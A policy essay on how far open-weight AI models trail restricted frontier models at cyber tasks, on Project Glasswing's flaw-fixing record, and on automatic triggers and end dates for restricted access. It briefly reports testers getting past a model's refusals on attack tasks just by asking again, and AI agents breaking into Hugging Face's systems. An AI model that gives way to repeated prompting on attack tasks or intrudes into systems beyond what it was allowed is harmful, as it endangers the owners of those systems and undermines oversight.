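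### How long the buffer lasts

The usual measure is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

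Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For its May figure, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the dates. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled test results. This rule is generous, and requiring the open model's score to be higher outright raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

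In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results from its own tests of the models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. But on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

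AISI's simulated networks had nobody defending them, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected targets. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, putting Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber ability. This doesn't prove the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests. The lag may also depend on which part of an attack a test measures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own claim that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed them at building exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.

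The average lag of open models could be a poor guide to when they will match Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI places about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open models keep following the trend six or seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after its launch, in May or June 2027. They could do so much sooner if their developers learn to copy whatever produced the jump, for instance through distillation. Defenders would be wise to plan for a shorter period, such as five months. They would lose little by finishing early, but if they plan for 13 months and have only five, most of their flaws may still be unrepaired when attackers gain the capability.

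### What defenders did with early access

Outsiders can partly check Project Glasswing's public record. OpenAI's Daybreak is much harder to judge because comparable figures are hard to find.

Glasswing started with about 50 partners and then added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. SecureWorld's *Alert* lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among Glasswing's members. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By October, Anthropic claimed that at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds had been found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

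Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence of repairs. It says it fixed 423 security bugs in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and published a record of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's May figures for disclosures and fixes. The later counts come from two outside checks, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells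 data on software flaws.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed (May) or listed in the ledger (later) | 1,596 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, as a share of the row above it | 6% | 7% | 3% |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, contrasts the 217 fixes with the thousands of flaws reported. Dividing 217 by the 37,966 findings gives about 0.6%, but that figure is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. The November share is low partly because Anthropic had recently added thousands of entries. The ledger may also miss some fixes. In September it showed 202 while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, a difference Garrity could not explain. The ledger also leaves out any fixes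 Glasswing's partners made in their own products.

The outside checks also cast doubt on how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic's figures are more favorable. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they had checked by May, though a confirmed flaw isn't necessarily serious.

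There were too few people to check and repair all the software flaws being reported, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. Companies that could repair their own code did better, even with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic's business customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

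Many organisations had to wait for others to protect them. IBM and Red Hat run a repair programme that has fixed more than 400 flaws in Java libraries (code that many programs share). Its customers get fixes for the old versions they run, but everyone else has to wait for the public release, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). The companies did not name the libraries, so outsiders can't tell whether they are at risk.

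On 6 October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic let more security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers apply for access to its restricted models. The tier with the fewest safeguards is still reserved for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic and the US government vet the group's members together.

### A late start

Suppose open-weight models will match a restricted model after five months, and an organisation needs one month with the restricted model to find the flaws in its own systems and three more to repair them. If it repairs them at a steady pace, the share it has repaired by the time open-weight models catch up depends on when the gatekeeper gives it access.

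| Admitted | Finds its flaws by | Finishes repairs by | Share repaired at month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Month 1 | Month 4 | All |
| Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 5 | All |
| Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 7 | One-third |
| Never, so it waits for the open model | Month 6 | Month 9 | None |

The organisation admitted in month 3 will be exposed for two months. Halving its search time would save only two weeks, while halving its repair time would save six. It will have fixed only a third of its flaws when the open model appears, so it should repair the most dangerous ones first. Better still, it could start searching with a public model before it is admitted. That model would miss some of the subtler flaws but still find many.

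If users take another month to install the updates, even an organisation admitted immediately has no time to spare. A small supplier that joins late can therefore endanger a large customer that joined early and fixed all its own code.

A security team that got access to Mythos in October, six months after the first partners, would already be too late if the five-month estimate of the lag is correct. If the 13-month estimate is correct, the team would finish in month 10 and have three months left.

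### The case against relying on restriction

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from protection. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening its own control over frontier models. It also warns that a few companies and agencies could gain power over everyone else, and that restrictions made for one unusual model could set a precedent for less well-meaning companies.

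The administration might have wanted the cut even without the restriction, so the budget proposal doesn't show that restriction caused it. Anthropic restricted Mythos and also gave defenders money and free use of its models, so restricting access doesn't have to replace supporting defenders. The worry about power is better founded, because in 2026 a few companies and officials decided who could use the newest models.

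Other critics doubt that restriction can work at all. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had already closed the gap. That was premature, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and even military confrontation to control. Those controls were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, and nobody can control copies of a published model in that way.

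Supporters of restriction reply that defenders need more time than attackers to adapt to a new model. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that limits on access to some AI capabilities will become increasingly necessary. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

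Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, and he thinks a defence that works once can stop millions of other attacks. This is a good argument for giving defenders models they can run themselves, but a weaker one for releasing every ability immediately, because few hospitals have engineers like Hugging Face's.

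The two sides disagree less about short delays than about permanent control. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and Toner, who rejects indefinite control, thinks delaying the spread of new abilities is useful. Making sure that a temporary restriction ends is the harder problem.

### Setting an end date

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a fixed two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, and then published them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the most capable models for security work. Anthropic says that fixing a single serious flaw found by Mythos takes about two weeks on average, so Z.ai's delay was probably too short to protect many people.

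If restricted access had an end date, the gatekeeper would have to justify any extension in public. Without one, those who lack access have to persuade the gatekeeper to lift the restriction, and the firms that already have access have little reason to help them. An end date would also make a place on the approved list less valuable to a large firm. If its competitors were sure to get the model in five months, it would spend less on lobbying for a place. Organisations still waiting could plan their repairs around the date, and could appeal at once if it was too late for them.

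The end date for restricted access should apply to a particular model or ability. If a rule instead restricted "the most capable model", each new release would restart the period and the restriction would never end. The restriction should also end early if an open-weight model reaches the same level, because it would then mainly keep out people who obey the rules.

Security researchers have long used deadlines of this kind. They normally report a flaw privately to the software's maker, then make it public after 90 days or about 45 days after a fix, whichever comes first, so the maker can't keep it quiet indefinitely.

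Glasswing's record shows that a deadline alone does not get flaws fixed. In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was small partly because most of the 90-day period remained. By September, that period had ended for all 1,596 flaws it had disclosed by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes on its dashboard were for those flaws, maintainers had repaired only about a quarter of them. A government that sets an end date should therefore also pay people to make the repairs, starting with software that many essential services share.

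Some AI capabilities should not become public on a date chosen in advance. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop and distribute. For a capability that could help someone start a pandemic, the scheduled date could trigger a review instead of a release. At each review, the gatekeeper would have to publish what it had done to prepare since the last one. Defenders with a legitimate need could apply for access in the meantime.

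## Plans, triggers and rehearsals made in advance

Before a crisis, a government can choose an indicator to watch, the threshold at which it will act, the measure that then starts, the office that runs it, the budget and the end date. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that AI could go from a toy to a transformative technology in the years Congress takes to pass a law. An automatic measure avoids that delay because Congress votes on it beforehand, but the people who write it have to guess what the crisis will look like.

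### Unemployment benefits that extend themselves

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. In 1970 Congress created Extended Benefits, which adds weeks automatically in states where unemployment is high. Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are drawing regular benefits. The extra weeks start when this rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may add a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

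The insured unemployment rate leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, so it can fall while the unemployed get poorer. In 1981 Congress made the extra weeks of benefits harder to trigger, and few states qualified in the recession of 1990–91. Congress passed a separate emergency programme in November 1991, eight months after that recession ended.

The comparison with earlier years can stop the benefits too soon. If a state's unemployment rate rises from 5% to 10% and stays there, the state qualifies for two years. In the third year the rate is no higher than in the previous two years, so the extra weeks end although just as many people are out of work. Congress anticipated this after the 2008 crisis and let states compare against the previous three years, but that only postponed the problem. California's extended benefits stopped in May 2012, when its unemployment rate was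 close to 11%.

Fixed dates can fail in the same way. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. The payments stopped on schedule, although unemployment was still above 10%. Congress had chosen a flat sum because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's old wage, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) notes that old state systems took months to carry out emergency extensions, and wants extra weeks of benefits to start automatically and uniformly across states because the present triggers "can fire late and unevenly".

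A more sensitive trigger gives more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send people money once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. That rule would have detected every American recession since 1970 near its start. It gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, partly because unemployment had risen as more people started looking for work.

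### Repairing computers for the year 2000

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so programmers feared the machines would read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the spending was necessary.

The repairs to large systems were probably worth making, though some of the money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed soon anyway. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States and had few failures. But some of these countries relied less on computers, and all of them could install repairs that software companies had already written for customers elsewhere. Unrepaired faults also did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women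 and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Y2K bug was unusually easy to prepare for. Everyone knew the deadline, and an engineer could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Most owners of faulty systems also had a reason to fix them, because they would suffer from their own failures. Outsiders added pressure where that incentive was not enough. American bank regulators set dates by which banks had to finish testing, and a congressman, Stephen Horn, published grades for each federal agency. A 1998 law protected companies from lawsuits over honest statements about their readiness, which made it safer to admit problems and share solutions. In spring 1999 hundreds of Wall Street firms traded with one another on test systems set to the new year.

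No one knows when an access gap might open, and a company or agency that restricts a model avoids most of the harm to those it leaves out. Public grades and outside deadlines would therefore matter more than they did in 1999.

### Plans for a pandemic

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they were prepared for an epidemic. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, but in the Covid-19 pandemic both had more deaths than many rich countries with lower scores. New Zealand, in 35th place, had hardly any excess deaths in the first two years, but it is a remote island country that could close its borders, so its result alone is weak evidence against the index. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between such scores and infection rates, but it did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted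 the government and one another. However, after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* found that better-prepared countries did lose fewer people, with the United States as a conspicuous exception.

The British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016, in a three-day exercise called Cygnus with more than 900 participants. The report on Cygnus concluded that the country's plans were not good enough and listed 22 lessons. Officials had fully acted on only eight of them by the time Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The main national plan dated from 2011 and was designed for an influenza pandemic.

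After a coronavirus called MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. In December 2019, health officials rehearsed the arrival of an unknown pneumonia from China. They met test manufacturers in late January 2020 and authorised the first Covid-19 kit on 4 February, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. In the United States, the government's own test kits were faulty, and regulators did not loosen the rules for other laboratories until 29 February.

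Britain and South Korea both had written plans and held exercises. South Korea had also put the legal power in place and knew which companies would make the tests, whereas nobody could compel British ministries to finish the 22 tasks. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a remedy, but only for major biological incidents. After one, the government would have to publish a review with legal deadlines for corrections, and an independent body would follow up on anything left undone. The same rule would be useful after an exercise.

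The pandemic also tested an automatic trigger. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would send investors' money to poor countries if an epidemic met certain conditions. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because the rules also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19 in April 2020, after the disease had spread across the world. The conditions that protected investors from losses on small outbreaks also prevented the money from arriving in time to help stop one early.

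### What companies and their critics propose

Anthropic's economic framework comes closest to a plan with triggers, because it ties measures to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would open investment accounts for all citizens and top up the wages of people who had to take lower-paid jobs. At about 10%, the government would extend unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would support rules on how fast companies may replace workers. For unemployment above any historical peak, the framework lists options such as a universal basic income without endorsing any of them.

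Taken literally, the 10% threshold would be late. After the 2008 crisis, national unemployment reached 10% in only one month, October 2009, 22 months after the recession began. Anthropic suggests watching wages and other signs too, and wants a small government unit to issue warnings. It does not specify which sign would start which measure, or for how long. It does recognise that triggers don't suit slow measures, so it would start investment accounts, which need years to grow, while unemployment is still low.

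In his essay, Amodei compares AI to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block a model that fails external tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also proposes that anyone facing government action should have AI at least as capable as what the government uses in their case. The essay gives no thresholds or end dates for its job measures, and Fortune (2026) found few details of the $200 million that Anthropic had promised towards them.

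Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* is more specific. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. In an emergency, an agency could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The rules would cover only developers that have very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare start-ups and leave the costs to companies that can afford them, such as Anthropic. The tighter controls Amodei wants on chip sales to China would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Neither document limits how long a developer may keep a strong model for itself and its chosen partners.

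OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April. The paper proposes cash and training vouchers that would start automatically when warning indicators crossed set thresholds and end when conditions settled, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Neither that article nor OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* names an indicator or a number. On its page for the paper, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". One of them is a "right to AI", meaning affordable access and training for everyone. This would help people who have no AI, and it would bring OpenAI customers, but a right to a basic chatbot would not have given anyone access to Project Glasswing.

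Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* considers OpenAI's paper more comprehensive than anything from public policymakers, while Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats it as advertising. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to special aid for particular industries. An earlier programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, helped only workers who could show that they had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and the institute thinks such narrow rules made it fall short. Proving that AI caused a dismissal could be harder still, since a company may automate and lose orders in the same year. Searchlight would instead improve benefits for all unemployed workers.

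OpenAI's separate blueprint for federal law, from June, would require the federal testing agency, CAISI, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the agency could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. A staff shortage at CAISI would therefore benefit the developer. The blueprint would also replace state AI laws, and Khan warns that Congress might cancel those laws years before the federal tests exist. She also doubts that the definitions will come quickly. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

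*What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay by Weyl, Evans and White in Noema magazine, criticises Amodei for listing areas that need "reimagining" without examining what the work would involve. It covers 12 areas, from identity checks to education, and gives many examples but no thresholds, budgets or responsible offices. It opens with the order that shut down Anthropic's models in June but does not discuss who should decide on access. Weyl and White work at Microsoft and Evans works partly at Google, but one of their main proposals would make it harder for big platforms to lock customers in. It calls for common standards that let different companies' AI agents work together.

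*Building Political Superintelligence* distrusts company promises because a developer that writes its own rules can rewrite them the next day. It suggests conditional commitments, in which a company would agree now that, once its competitors had agreed to the same, it would accept an outside reviewer with the power to halt its work. Companies could set up such a trigger without waiting for Congress, but they would need someone neutral to judge whether two commitments are equivalent. A company that expects its rivals to refuse could also make the promise without expecting to have to keep it.

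### A plan for a 12-month access gap

None of these proposals sets out what should happen if the public falls far behind the best-placed users. The plan below is an example for the United States, and its numbers are only reasonable starting points.

Each quarter, an office tests the best model that any adult or company can use without individual approval. It compares the result with the best score that any restricted model had reached 12 months earlier. If the public model still does worse, the gap has passed 12 months. A model that a developer keeps for its own staff counts as restricted from the day the staff start using it for research. The office needs last year's scores, so developers have to start reporting at least a year before it can raise an alarm. It measures the gap separately for general work and cybersecurity, because open-weight models trail by different amounts in each.

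A small statistical office in the executive branch, perhaps at the National Science Foundation, could do the measuring and set off the alarm. The Commerce Department should not do this, since it restricts access itself and would be judging its own decisions. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would be more independent but cannot set off the alarm. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of the GAO trigger automatic spending cuts, because Congress could remove him. The president might put pressure on the statistical office, as Trump did in August 2025 when he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A second team, drawn at random from qualified evaluators, would therefore repeat every test, and the GAO would publish an audit of both teams' work.

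| Stage | What starts it | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The law takes effect | Developers report every strong model in use, and the office publishes the gap each quarter | No end date |
| Warning | Gap passes 9 months | Gatekeepers publish how many organisations they have admitted, refused and removed, with reasons | Gap falls below 9 months |
| Alarm | Gap passes 12 months in both tests | Hospitals, utilities, public defenders and independent researchers can get supervised access | After 180 days, or earlier if the gap falls below 9 months |

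At the alarm stage, developers would still run the model on their own servers, log its use and keep its safeguards. They would set aside up to 5% of the computing power they use to run it and charge the government at cost. If 2,000 organisations each used $50,000 worth in 180 days, the bill would be $100 million, which Congress would approve in advance. Access could continue for another 180 days if new tests still showed a gap of more than 12 months. Any further extension would need a vote in Congress. This avoids cutting people off on an arbitrary date while the problem continues, as happened in July 2020, without giving officials a permanent emergency power. For abilities that could help someone start a pandemic, an alarm would trigger only a public review.

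Anyone could send the office evidence that its figure was wrong and get an answer within 21 days. A petition with 50,000 signatures, or a request from a state attorney general, would force a new test. These routes have to be open even when no alarm has sounded, because the people most likely to notice a gap are those who have been refused access by gatekeepers. A developer with evidence of danger could ask a court to suspend the access, and an organisation left out could take its case to a panel drawn by lot.

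The first partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026. If no public model matched its cyber ability, the plan would trigger a warning in January 2027 and an alarm in April 2027. On the slower estimate, open-weight models would catch up only a month or two after the alarm. A 12-month threshold protects against lasting exclusion, but a government worried about software flaws would need a shorter one for cybersecurity.

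### A false alarm and a missed one

Suppose a restricted model scored 64 out of 100 last year and the best public model now scores 60 in both tests, which sets off the alarm. Six weeks later, a university shows that both teams gave the public model too little time on each task. When given as much time as the restricted model had, the public model scores 66, so the gap was less than 12 months. By then the government has spent about $23 million of its $100 million, and a few organisations have had access they did not need. The office publishes the mistake, corrects its method and ends the programme.

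A missed alarm would be harder to notice. The restricted model might have scored 97 last year and the public one 98 now, so the official gap is close to zero. But the test has become too easy to distinguish strong models, and the restricted model is still far better at long, difficult attacks. Its few users have been repairing their systems for 14 months while everyone else waited. Nobody outside finds out until criminals get a similar model and break into several hospitals. The office could reduce this risk by replacing any test on which a model scores above 90, and by protecting employees who report that a developer has left a model off its list.

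If missing a real gap would cost $400 million more than the programme, and a false alarm would waste $23 million, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real gap is above 23/423, or about 5%. The calculation leaves out the danger that wider access lets in an attacker, and the trust that people lose in an office that is often wrong. That loss of trust is a good reason to begin with disclosure at nine months, when a mistake does little harm.

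### Rehearsing the plan

The easiest way to rehearse a trigger is to test it on past data. Congress could have learned from a few hours with old unemployment figures that the extended benefits would stop during a long slump. Officials could likewise test the access plan on the models of 2024 to 2026 and see how often its trigger would have been met.

An organisation can also stop using its main AI supplier for a day as a test, much as engineers set computer clocks forward to test them for the year 2000. A hospital might find that nobody remembers how to draw up the staff rota by hand, or that its backup model can't read its records. It should start with work that can safely wait, and fix any problems it finds before testing more important work.

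The US federal cybersecurity agency held two exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024 and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. The exercises dealt with attacks involving AI systems, so they did not test what agencies would do if a supplier or the government withdrew a model. OpenAI proposes "model-containment playbooks" for dangerous models that have already spread. Such a playbook should name who makes the first phone call, and an exercise should check that the call is answered.

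Simulations with AI agents could test more versions of a plan than people have time for. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done. This is weak evidence about how human officials would behave, but a useful warning about plans that need many approvals.

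### Staff who can test what they buy

An office can run the tests in such a plan only if it has people who know how to get a model to perform at its best. Khan notes that the government lacks the access, methods and developers' talent that frontier evaluations require. Congress has even less capacity. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Weyl and colleagues want it to rebuild its ability to analyse technology. The old office had about 140 full-time staff and cost roughly $22 million a year, less than the cost of the false alarm described above.

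Weyl and his co-authors recommend lending experts between companies, universities and government, as the UK AI Security Institute does. This is the fastest way to bring in skills. The experts should not work on their own employer's models, and the government also needs permanent staff who remain after the lent experts leave.

Officials outside the testing office need practical knowledge too. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports an experiment in which AI gave sensible advice on shareholder votes, much like that of professional advisers, but reversed it when someone reworded the proposal slightly. An official who had seen only a supplier's demonstration would not know this. Before an agency relies on a model, its own staff should test it on real cases and check whether rewording them changes the answer. Public defenders and legal aid lawyers would need the same training to make good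 use of the equally capable AI that Amodei's right would give their clients.

### Explaining the plan to the public

The year 2000 computer repairs left many people believing that experts had invented the danger. Agencies could make such disbelief less likely by publishing faults as they fix them, so that people can see what the work prevented. During the pandemic, Taiwan put live maps online showing which shops had masks, and ministers answered rumours with jokes about themselves. Weyl and his co-authors give credit for this response to systems that volunteers and officials had built years earlier, after protests in 2014.

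The access gap could become as familiar as the unemployment rate if the office published it on a fixed day with a plain example, such as "The public can now do what approved companies could do seven months ago." A statement like that is easy to understand and dispute. Schools and libraries could explain how to challenge the figure when they teach people to use AI, because a petition with 50,000 signatures is a realistic way to object only if many people know what they are signing.
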